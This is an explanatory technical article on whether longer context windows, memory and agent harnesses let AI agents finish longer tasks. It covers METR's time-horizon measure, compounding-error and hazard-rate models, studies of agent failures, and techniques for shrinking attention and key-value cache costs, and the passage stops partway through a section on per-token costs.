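# Context windows, memory and tool-using agents as routes to longer AI tasks

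## What task length, context length and memory mean

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. People first used them mainly to answer one request at a time. Developers now also build them into agents, systems in which a model works towards a goal over many steps by running programs, searching, editing files and reading the results. The tasks that such systems can finish have grown from ones that take a skilled person a few seconds in 2019 to ones that take many hours in 2026. Many people in the field expect three developments to continue this growth: models that read more text at once, systems that keep information beyond the text a model is currently reading, and agents that coordinate tools and sub-tasks over long stretches of work.

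### Tokens, attention and the context window

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. The model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one.

Attention connects each token to the ones before it. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values, weighted accordingly. This lets the model link a pronoun at the end of a document to a name at the beginning.

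The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. Instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the model's own output all share it. A window of 1 million tokens holds about 750,000 English words. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, so any information the model needs about the current task must be in the window. Many models handle long texts less well than short ones, even when the text fits in the window.

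The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software can store them in a key-value cache. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains that the system then computes keys and values only for the newest token and looks up the rest, instead of recomputing them for all previous tokens at every step. The cache takes up more computer memory as the text grows. The survey classes it as a transient kind of memory, but it contains no information that is not in the text. If the cache is deleted and the text survives, the system can recompute it, which takes time.

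### The agent loop

Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails one of its tests. At the start, the context contains a system prompt (standing instructions and a list of available tools) and a description of the task. The model writes an action, such as a command to run the failing test. A language model only produces text, so other software must recognise the command, run it and append the result, in this case an error message, to the context. That software then calls the model again with the full, longer context. The model writes its next action, such as a request to open the file named in the error message, and the software adds the file's contents to the context. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is finished or when the attempt reaches a limit on tokens or time.

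In the simplest version of this loop, only the text passes from one call to the next. *ReFold* (2026), a proposal for shortening agents' contexts, divides that text into the system prompt and task, the agent's messages, and the tool results. The messages and tool results accumulate with every step, while the system prompt and task stay the same length.

The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work on long tasks, defines the agent as the part that decides on the next action, meaning the model and the prompting that turns its output into actions. The harness is everything that lets those decisions add up to work over time, including the control loop, the protected environment where tools run, the code that reads and writes stored notes, the rules for retrying after an error and the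 management of any sub-agents. Other writers use "agent" for the model and harness together, so a reader comparing two results has to check which is meant. Chen and colleagues think the harness is often what limits how long a task a system can complete. That claim is best read as provisional, because they also list how to divide credit between model and harness as an open measurement problem.

### Tokens held and tokens processed

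Each call sends the whole context again, and two counts of tokens therefore drift apart: the number an agent holds at a given moment and the number the model has processed since the attempt began. Take an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step, partly its own writing and partly tool results. After 500 steps it holds 2,000 × 500 = 1 million tokens. But the model processed 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, 6,000 at the third and so on up to 1 million at the last. Without caching, the total is

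2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 2,000 × 500 × 501 / 2 = 250.5 million tokens.

The number of tokens an agent holds in its context grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the total it has processed grows with the square of that number. After 1,000 steps, the same agent would hold 2 million tokens and would have processed about 1 billion.

Prompt caching removes most of the repeated work. The provider keeps the key-value cache after a call ends, and when the next call begins with the same text, the model resumes computing where the stored part ends. In the example, the model computes keys and values for 1 million tokens, once each, and the other 249.5 million token readings come from storage. Reusing stored tokens still takes compute, because every new token attends to all of them, and the cache occupies memory between calls. Providers charge a reduced rate for cached tokens. If a cached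 token cost a tenth of the full price, the 250.5 million tokens would cost about as much as 26 million uncached ones, a saving of about 90%.

Measured savings are somewhat lower than the idealised figure. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) evaluated four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks and found that prompt caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. The gap is probably due to shorter runs, the price of output tokens and calls that missed the cache. The cheapest caching strategy was not always the fastest, and caching only the system prompt gave the most consistent benefit across both cost and delay.

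Prompt caching requires the new prompt to match the old one token for token from the beginning. Above the first layer, a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so a change near the start makes everything stored after it out of date. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) cached documents under one system prompt and queried them under others. The standard caching software could not reuse the stored documents, so it recomputed them. Reusing the mismatched cache anyway gave comparable average scores over the 25 tasks of a long-text benchmark, but had substantial weaknesses when an answer required reasoning across several documents.

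This condition makes it expensive for an agent to remove old material from its context. If the harness in the example deletes a tool result from step 10 at step 400, the model has to process about 780,000 later tokens again at full price. *ReFold* therefore includes the loss of cached tokens when it compares the costs of different methods of shortening the context.

### Three properties that vary independently

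Chen and colleagues complain that people use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably, although the terms describe different things. A long-horizon task is one that takes many successive decisions or actions to complete. Context length is the number of tokens a model can attend to in one pass, and it depends on both the model and the software that serves it. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, which has it if information available at one step or session is still available at a later one, whether in the context, in an outside store or in the model's weights.

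An agent can complete a long task with a short context window. If the harness from the example replaces the accumulated history with a 5,000-token summary after every 50 steps, the agent still takes 500 steps, but its context never grows much beyond 105,000 tokens, about a tenth of what it would otherwise hold. The total processed without caching falls from 250 million tokens to under 30 million, including the calls that write the summaries. However, the agent loses any detail that a summary leaves out, and it may need that detail later.

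A short task can also require a long context. If a lawyer gives a model 900,000 tokens of contracts and asks when one of them expires, the task needs a very large context window but only one step.

A large context window does not give a system long-term memory. If a lawyer has a model read a set of contracts, then opens a new session the next morning with an empty context, the model can no longer use those contracts, however large its window is. An assistant with a small window can have long-term memory without ever doing a long task. It might store the fact that its user is vegetarian and apply it for months to requests that each take one step.

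"Long-term" is also ambiguous, which Chen and colleagues trace to two units of time. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. A session is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. A session can contain several episodes, and an episode can span several sessions if the system saves its state in between. In some papers on memory, "long-term" means persisting beyond the episode, and in others it means persisting beyond the session. An experiment in which a system recalls a user's preferences from last week is therefore weak evidence that an agent will remember at step 400 why it rejected a design at step 20.

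### The time horizon

The number of steps is an awkward way to compare the length of tasks, because it depends on who does the work. AI agents often write in one go code that a person would build up in several rounds. The most prominent measure of progress on long tasks uses human working time instead. It comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method.

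Kwa and colleagues first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, collecting more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in all. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes about 3 seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, working out from examples how to convert one data format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes 8 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples (for times of 1 hour and 4 hours, it is 2 hours).

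AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a scoring program marks every run as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the same curve crosses 80%.

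On this curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a 10-hour task. Its 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls the time horizon a measure of a task's difficulty. The horizon does not measure how long an AI system runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 8 hours in only a few hours. Similarly, running unattended for a week does not show that an agent has a one-week horizon.

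An agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks near its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a collection of short, separate tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is the typical long task, because each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

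The human times are less certain than the formula suggests. They describe people new to the project, and familiarity matters a great deal. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026 have times assigned by an expert because valid timings were missing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, estimated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which depends on ratios between horizons, moved by less than 10% in every variation.

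Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI systems rises with human time, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

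A published time horizon also measures a model together with a particular scaffold. METR tests several scaffolds for a new model on a small set of development tasks, picks one, and runs the main test under limits on tokens and time. It then checks whether the token budget was sufficient, because an agent that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it has made no mistake.

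## The argument that memory and coordination limit task length

Few people who expect memory and coordination to lengthen the tasks AI systems can finish spell out their reasoning. It needs five premises:

- A long task produces more information than a context window holds.
- Losing some of that information causes a large share of the failures on long tasks.
- Longer windows, memory outside the window, or dividing the work among several agents would make the information available again.
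- The model can use the information once it is available.
- Nothing else makes the agent fail first.

The last premise matters as much as the ones about memory, because an agent that makes a fatal mistake about every 20 steps will not finish a 1,000-step task, however much it can remember.

### Epoch AI's case for very long contexts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has made the fullest case for this argument, in an essay on long-context inference for its newsletter *Gradient Updates* (August 2025 or later, given a reference to GPT-5). Its main claim is that if models could work with 10 billion tokens of context at a bearable cost, they could keep learning after release by recording their work in the context and drawing on past mistakes and corrections. Whether this could replace other forms of continual learning is disputed. Aman Sanger of the coding-software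 company Cursor and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy have raised similar ideas.

The essay illustrates how small current windows are with a calculation about screen recordings. Epoch AI assumes two screenshots per second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens per second. A window of 1 million tokens then holds

1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000 seconds,

which is about half an hour of computer use. A window of 10 million tokens holds about six hours, and one of 10 billion holds about eight months. Those eight months assume recording around the clock. A person who works eight hours a day would need almost 700 working days to fill the same window.

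Text takes up much less room. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, roughly three research papers, and thinks for six hours at 125 words per minute, the speed of speech. That thinking is 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch AI rounds the total to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. In the body of the essay, it says more cautiously that 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience.

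On that estimate, a window of 1 million tokens holds about ten days of work recorded as text, or half an hour recorded as video. Whether a task outgrows the window therefore depends heavily on what the agent has to record. Coding agents work mostly in text, so they fill the window slowly. An agent that takes one screenshot per action also fills it far more slowly than one that takes two per second.

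Epoch AI expects longer contexts to improve training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Longer windows allow longer attempts and let models check long pieces of work. Epoch AI thinks this could be crucial to extending reasoning models to tasks that take weeks or months. This benefit would arise even if lost information rarely caused agents to fail.

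The essay acknowledges several obstacles. Experiments on tasks that last weeks also take weeks, which slows research. Long context windows can also be too expensive to run, which is why Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window. Companies would have to record much more of their work in a form that models can read, and text summaries may leave out the practical know-how that makes experience valuable. Epoch AI thinks these obstacles can be overcome, partly because it estimates that context windows are growing 30-fold each year.

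The argument assumes that nothing else fails before the context window fills. Vending-Bench, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, has a model run a vending machine business through a long series of simple tasks. Epoch AI concedes that models sometimes "derail" in this test and lose large sums well before their windows are full. The extra space in a larger window would not have prevented those failures.

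### Errors that accumulate

On a rival account, agents fail at long tasks because every step carries some risk of a mistake and long tasks have more steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent cannot repair a mistake. It then completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with

probability of success = p^n.

To find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

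n = ln s / ln p.

An agent that is 99% reliable per step has even odds of finishing a task of ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has even odds of finishing one of about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent finish a task about ten times as long at the same odds, with no change to its context window or memory.

Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, so progress can seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of the tasks a model can finish grows quickly.

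Better memory could raise p, since forgetting an instruction is one way to get a step wrong. But the formula predicts failure on long tasks even when the agent forgets nothing, so supporters of the memory argument need evidence that lost information causes many of the errors. If it does, the error rate should rise late in a task, when the window is full and the harness starts to drop or summarise old material.

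### The half-life model and its test

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute's worth of work if it has got that far. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material:

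probability of success = 0.5^(t / T50),

where t is again the human time for the task and T50, the 50% time horizon, acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. These ratios can be checked against METR's results.

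The measured gaps between the 80% and 50% horizons are wider than Ord's model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold gap across models, which corresponds to ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is much further from the prediction. On its original task suite, METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

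Perhaps agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The physician and blogger Fergus Hamilton tested this by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve adds one parameter, k, to Ord's model:

probability of success = exp(−(t / c)^k),

where c sets the scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. They persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to give up the constant hazard rate. Even so, a k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, and Claude Opus 4.5 would need a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected a value closer to the human one for this model and was puzzled when the estimate resembled those for other agents. He suggests that the data for any single model may be too noisy to tell.

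Differences between tasks could also produce the gap, as Ord had already noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its hazard rate is constant on every task, yet its overall success rate is 80% at about 40 minutes and 50% at about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The success rate falls quickly at first because of the hard tasks, then more slowly because the agent still completes most of the easy ones. Errors in the recorded human completion times can also widen the gap, because they mix easy and hard tasks at each recorded length.

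*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that the success curve alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's fitted curve is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from the task itself. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's repeated attempts at a METR task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Large differences between tasks therefore seem likely.

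Zhao's own estimates from repeated attempts point to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the original data. In the data from METR's newer suite, they point to one for nine out of ten models, but for none when the analysis includes only tasks whose human times come from actual attempts. Zhao also has to assume that a ten-minute task resembles the first ten minutes of a longer one. AI tools did much of the mathematics in the preprint. Even if the hazard does rise, the cause could be a context window that fills up, mistakes that lead to further mistakes, or long tasks that are harder per minute. Researchers have to observe individual steps to distinguish between these causes.

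### Failures with the information still in view

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary stayed in the context throughout, so a wrong total could not come from a bad plan or missing information.

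All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. The best model in this experiment was Qwen3-32B, which answered without writing out its reasoning. After 15 turns, it had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the assumption that p is constant.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, some right and some wrong. When the whole history was correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context itself was a problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. But adding wrong answers to the history made even these large models less accurate. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which a model becomes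 more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

This result weakens the premise that nothing else fails first and complicates the idea that keeping more of an agent's history helps. In a further test, the researchers let Gemma3 12B see only its most recent turns, and it kept going for longer as they shortened the window. A short window suits this task because the latest total contains everything the next step needs from earlier turns. If step 300 depended on an instruction from step 3, an agent with a short window would have lost it.

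Self-conditioning may matter less for current agents. Thinking versions of Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before they answer, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed attempts at more realistic tasks, and estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because it is often unclear in such tasks whether a given step was a mistake.

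The study also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Epoch AI uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its example of a 1-million-token context window, so a large window evidently did not guarantee long execution among 2025 models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, could not get past six additions without written reasoning.

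### Failures in longer agent tasks

Adding numbers is very different from the work people want agents to do. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied agents in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 trajectories from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, at a different length in each setting. For example, a robot agent that reliably moves a single cube may fail completely when it has to carry out three steps in a row, even though three steps are unlikely to fill a context window.

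Wang and colleagues then had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. Mistakes in following instructions, planning and dealing with the environment, together with errors that built on earlier ones, made up 72.5%. Memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions about the task made up the remaining 27.5%. False assumptions need not involve memory, so memory probably accounts for less than 27.5% of the failures.

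A memory limit means that information has left the context, as when an agent scrolls through a long list of contributors and the harness drops figures the agent saw earlier. In the cases that Wang and colleagues classify as forgetting, the information is still in the context. For example, an agent told never to touch the payments tables in a database later proposes to delete an index on them, even though it still has the instruction. More context space would help with the lost figures, but the ignored instruction counts against the premise that models can use the information they have.

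The paper reports that planning errors and memory-related failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, which supports the premise that lost information matters on long tasks. However, the shares above combine tasks of all lengths, and one failure can belong to several categories. The labels are also uncertain. On 40 trajectories, two human experts reached an agreement of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model reached 0.84 with a human annotator, but this shows only that it can reproduce one person's judgement.

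Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how models' success changes with the time a task takes a human. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 attempts. In the plain harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours. It then levelled off, at 52.1% on tasks of 2 hours or more.

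The type of work made a large difference. On a score that gives partial credit, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, against 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. This fits the idea that risk grows with the number of steps an agent takes, regardless of how long a human would need.

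Khanal and colleagues go further and claim that success falls faster than p^n predicts. They assume that tasks of 5 to 30 minutes need twice as many steps as the shortest ones, and tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours four times as many. Two of their examples fall short of the prediction, but on the same assumption, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on the tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.9% on the shortest tasks, so it should have scored 0.929^4 ≈ 74% on these longer ones, but it scored 84.8%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would slow the decline in this way, as it does in METR's data.

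Their figures on early failures are more informative. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of attempts that ended before the agent completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. An agent that fails this early has probably not lost much information from its context window, so some long tasks seem to be harder from the start.

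The second harness tested a simple form of memory. The agent could write notes on a scratchpad, and the harness inserted them into the system prompt at every step. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, the notes didn't improve any model's partial-credit score. Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse and four as unchanged. Kimi K2.5 had the largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.71.

That result is evidence against adding notes by default, but it is a poor test of whether memory helps when a task doesn't fit in the context window. Each attempt had a budget of 120,000 input tokens, which means few agents can have lost information that the notes could restore. If the budget counts the whole context again at every call, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step uses it up in 15 steps, or sooner if every prompt also includes its notes.

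## How context windows were lengthened and what a long one costs

The most direct way to let a model process more of a long task at once is to enlarge its context window. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, could take in 512 tokens, while several leading models of 2026 accept about 1 million. Developers faced two obstacles. Models trained on short texts had not been trained on later positions, and the computation and memory needed to process a text grew quickly with its length. Developers have largely overcome the first obstacle and greatly reduced the second, but producing a token late in a long context still takes more computation and memory than producing an early one.

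### Positions beyond the training length

Attention on its own takes no account of word order. Most current models add it through rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. The model divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token's position:

angle of pair i at position m = m × b^(−2i/d) radians.

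Here d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is a constant, originally 10,000. When the model compares a query with a key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart the two tokens are.

If d is 128, the fastest pair completes a full turn about every 6 tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. During training on texts of 4,096 tokens, the fastest pair passes through every angle many times, but the slowest never turns more than 27 degrees. In a text of 32,768 tokens, the slowest pair turns 217 degrees between the first token and the last. The model was not trained on such angles, and its output tends to break down.

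In 2023, researchers found that they could divide every position by a constant. Dividing by 8 brings the 217 degrees back to 27, but it also shrinks the angle between neighbouring tokens in the fastest pair from 57 degrees to 7, which makes nearby word order harder to distinguish. YaRN, a refinement from the same year, leaves the fast pairs unchanged and rescales the slow ones. Developers then train the model for a while on long texts so that it adapts to the new angles.

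### Exact attention in blocks

The number of comparisons is harder to deal with. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of queries, keys and values in parallel. Each head compares every token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons per head, or 500 billion for 1 million tokens. Older software wrote all the resulting weights to memory, where at 2 bytes each they would take up 1 TB per head in each layer.

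FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, avoids storing them. The difficulty is that each weight is a share of a total:

weight of token s = exp(score of s) / sum of exp(scores) over all the tokens the query can see.

FlashAttention reads the keys and values in blocks small enough for the processor's fast internal memory. For each query, it keeps one running total of the scores' exponentials and another of the values multiplied by those exponentials, so it can use each score before computing the rest. Dividing the second total by the first at the end gives the same answer as the older method, apart from rounding. The memory needed now grows in proportion to the length of the text, not with its square.

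Ring attention (2023) spreads the same calculation over many machines. Each machine holds one stretch of the text, and the machines pass their keys and values around in a circle until they have compared every query with every earlier key. Neither method reduces the number of comparisons, so a text ten times as long still needs a hundred times as many.

### The size of the key-value cache

The key-value cache spares the model from recomputing earlier tokens, but its size becomes a problem of its own:

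bytes per token = layers × key-value heads × head size × 2 × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. For a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the formula gives

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB per token. A context of 1 million tokens needs about 328 GB. That is more than the combined memory of four Nvidia H100 processors, which have 80 GB each, and it serves only one user and leaves out the model itself.

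This example already assumes grouped-query attention, in which eight query heads share one set of keys and values. In the original design, every query head had its own set, so a model with 64 heads per layer would need eight times as much memory, 2.6 TB, for the same context. Storing each number in 1 byte would halve the example's cache to 164 GB. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced latent attention, which stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and derives the keys and values of all the heads from it.

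### Selecting which tokens to read

With a smaller cache, the model still reads every stored token each time it writes a new one. Sparse attention reduces the reading. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company added it to an existing model with a window of 128,000 tokens. For each new token, a layer works in three steps:

1. A small extra component, the indexer, computes several short queries for the new token and compares them with a short key stored for each earlier token s. The score is Σ w_j × max(0, q_j · k_s), where q_j is the j-th short query, w_j is a weight computed from the new token, and k_s is the short key.
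2. The layer selects the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores.
3. The layer performs ordinary attention over those 2,048 tokens and skips the rest.

When the window is full, the third step reads about one token in 63.

The selection only works if the indexer picks the tokens that full attention would have weighted heavily. DeepSeek therefore froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to reproduce the weights of full attention, summed over all heads. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. In its own tests, DeepSeek found no substantial loss compared with the previous model on short or long tasks.

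The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its work for each generated token grows in proportion to the length of the context, as *ADIndex* (2026) points out. A single comparison takes little computation, but every layer repeats the scoring, and according to *IndexCache* (2026) it becomes a significant part of the computation used for attention at long lengths. Selection also doesn't shrink the cache, because a later token may have to attend to any of the earlier ones.

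### Merging tokens before selecting them

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) addresses both problems by merging stored tokens. The model has a window of 1 million tokens and alternates between two kinds of attention layer.

The first kind, compressed sparse attention, merges the cache entries of every m tokens into one. Each number in the merged entry is a weighted average of the corresponding numbers for the individual tokens, and the model learns how to set the weights. Each merged entry also draws on the previous block of m tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. The indexer then scores the merged entries instead of single tokens, and the layer reads only the highest-scoring ones.

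The second kind, heavily compressed attention, uses much larger blocks and reads all the merged entries instead of selecting some. With illustrative block sizes of 4 tokens in the first kind of layer and 100 in the second, a context of 1 million tokens would leave 250,000 entries to score in the first and 10,000 to read in the second.

Both kinds also keep a small number of the most recent tokens unmerged. Recent tokens usually matter most, and a new token cannot attend to the merged entry for its own block because that entry would include tokens the model has not yet written. For older tokens, merging probably blurs details such as exact numbers, though some layers can still select small blocks.

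DeepSeek estimates that with 1 million tokens in context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache. It also puts the V4 cache at about 2% of the size needed by a model with 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the settings in the example above. That would reduce the example's 328 GB to about 6.6 GB, which fits easily on one processor.

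*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next design, which shrinks the cache further. Groups of layers share a single compressed cache, most of it stored at 4 bits per number. The part that grows with the whole context needs 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for 1 million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed about 389,000 bytes per token, which is 437 times as much and slightly more than the model in the example needs.

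DeepSeek calculates that the computation needed to generate one token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to 1 million. That figure includes arithmetic operations but not the time spent storing and moving data, which DeepSeek calls increasingly prominent bottlenecks. The price of a token may therefore rise by more than a quarter.

### Hybrids with a fixed-size state

Another way to limit the cache is to replace most attention layers with layers whose memory does not grow. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes two such hybrids from the Qwen series, Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3 Coder Next. In both, three layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet alternate with one layer of full attention.

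A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a square table of numbers, S, for each head and updates it with every token. The new token supplies a key k, a value v, a query q and two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β:

1. Multiply S by α, so that older information fades.
2. Look up the value that the table currently returns for the key: v_old = S k.
3. Move the stored value towards the new one: S becomes S + β (v − v_old) kᵀ.
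4. Read out the result for the query: output = S q.

If β is 1 and k has length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one stored under that key. If β is close to 0, the token barely changes the table.

With a head size of 128, the table holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary cache needs for 64 tokens. It stays that size even after 1 million tokens. However, such a table can hold at most 128 unrelated keys before their values interfere, so the layer loses details of a long text. The remaining full-attention layers keep every token available.

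If three quarters of the layers in the 80-layer example were of this type, only 20 would need a growing cache. The cache would shrink from 328 GB to 82 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the tables. This is a much smaller saving than V4's, but the two methods could be combined, because the remaining attention layers could also compress their caches.

Other hybrids use sliding-window attention, in which a layer attends to only a fixed number of recent tokens. Google's Gemma 4 31B mixes layers that have a 1,024-token window with layers that attend to the whole context, and Step 3.7 Flash has three layers with a 512-token window for every layer with full attention. Designs in which the computation per token stays constant as the context grows have existed for years, but Belcak and colleagues note that no popular model relies on them entirely.

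### What a token costs late in a long context

Belcak and colleagues measured how much of the cost remains in current open-weight models. They ran three models on servers with 8 or 16 H100 processors and varied the maximum context length. The requests had random lengths up to that maximum and caches prepared in advance, and the model wrote exactly 1,024 tokens for each. The researchers varied the number of simultaneous requests and recorded the highest total output at which all the caches still fitted in memory. They converted that output into a cost per token at a rental price of $3.85 per processor-hour.

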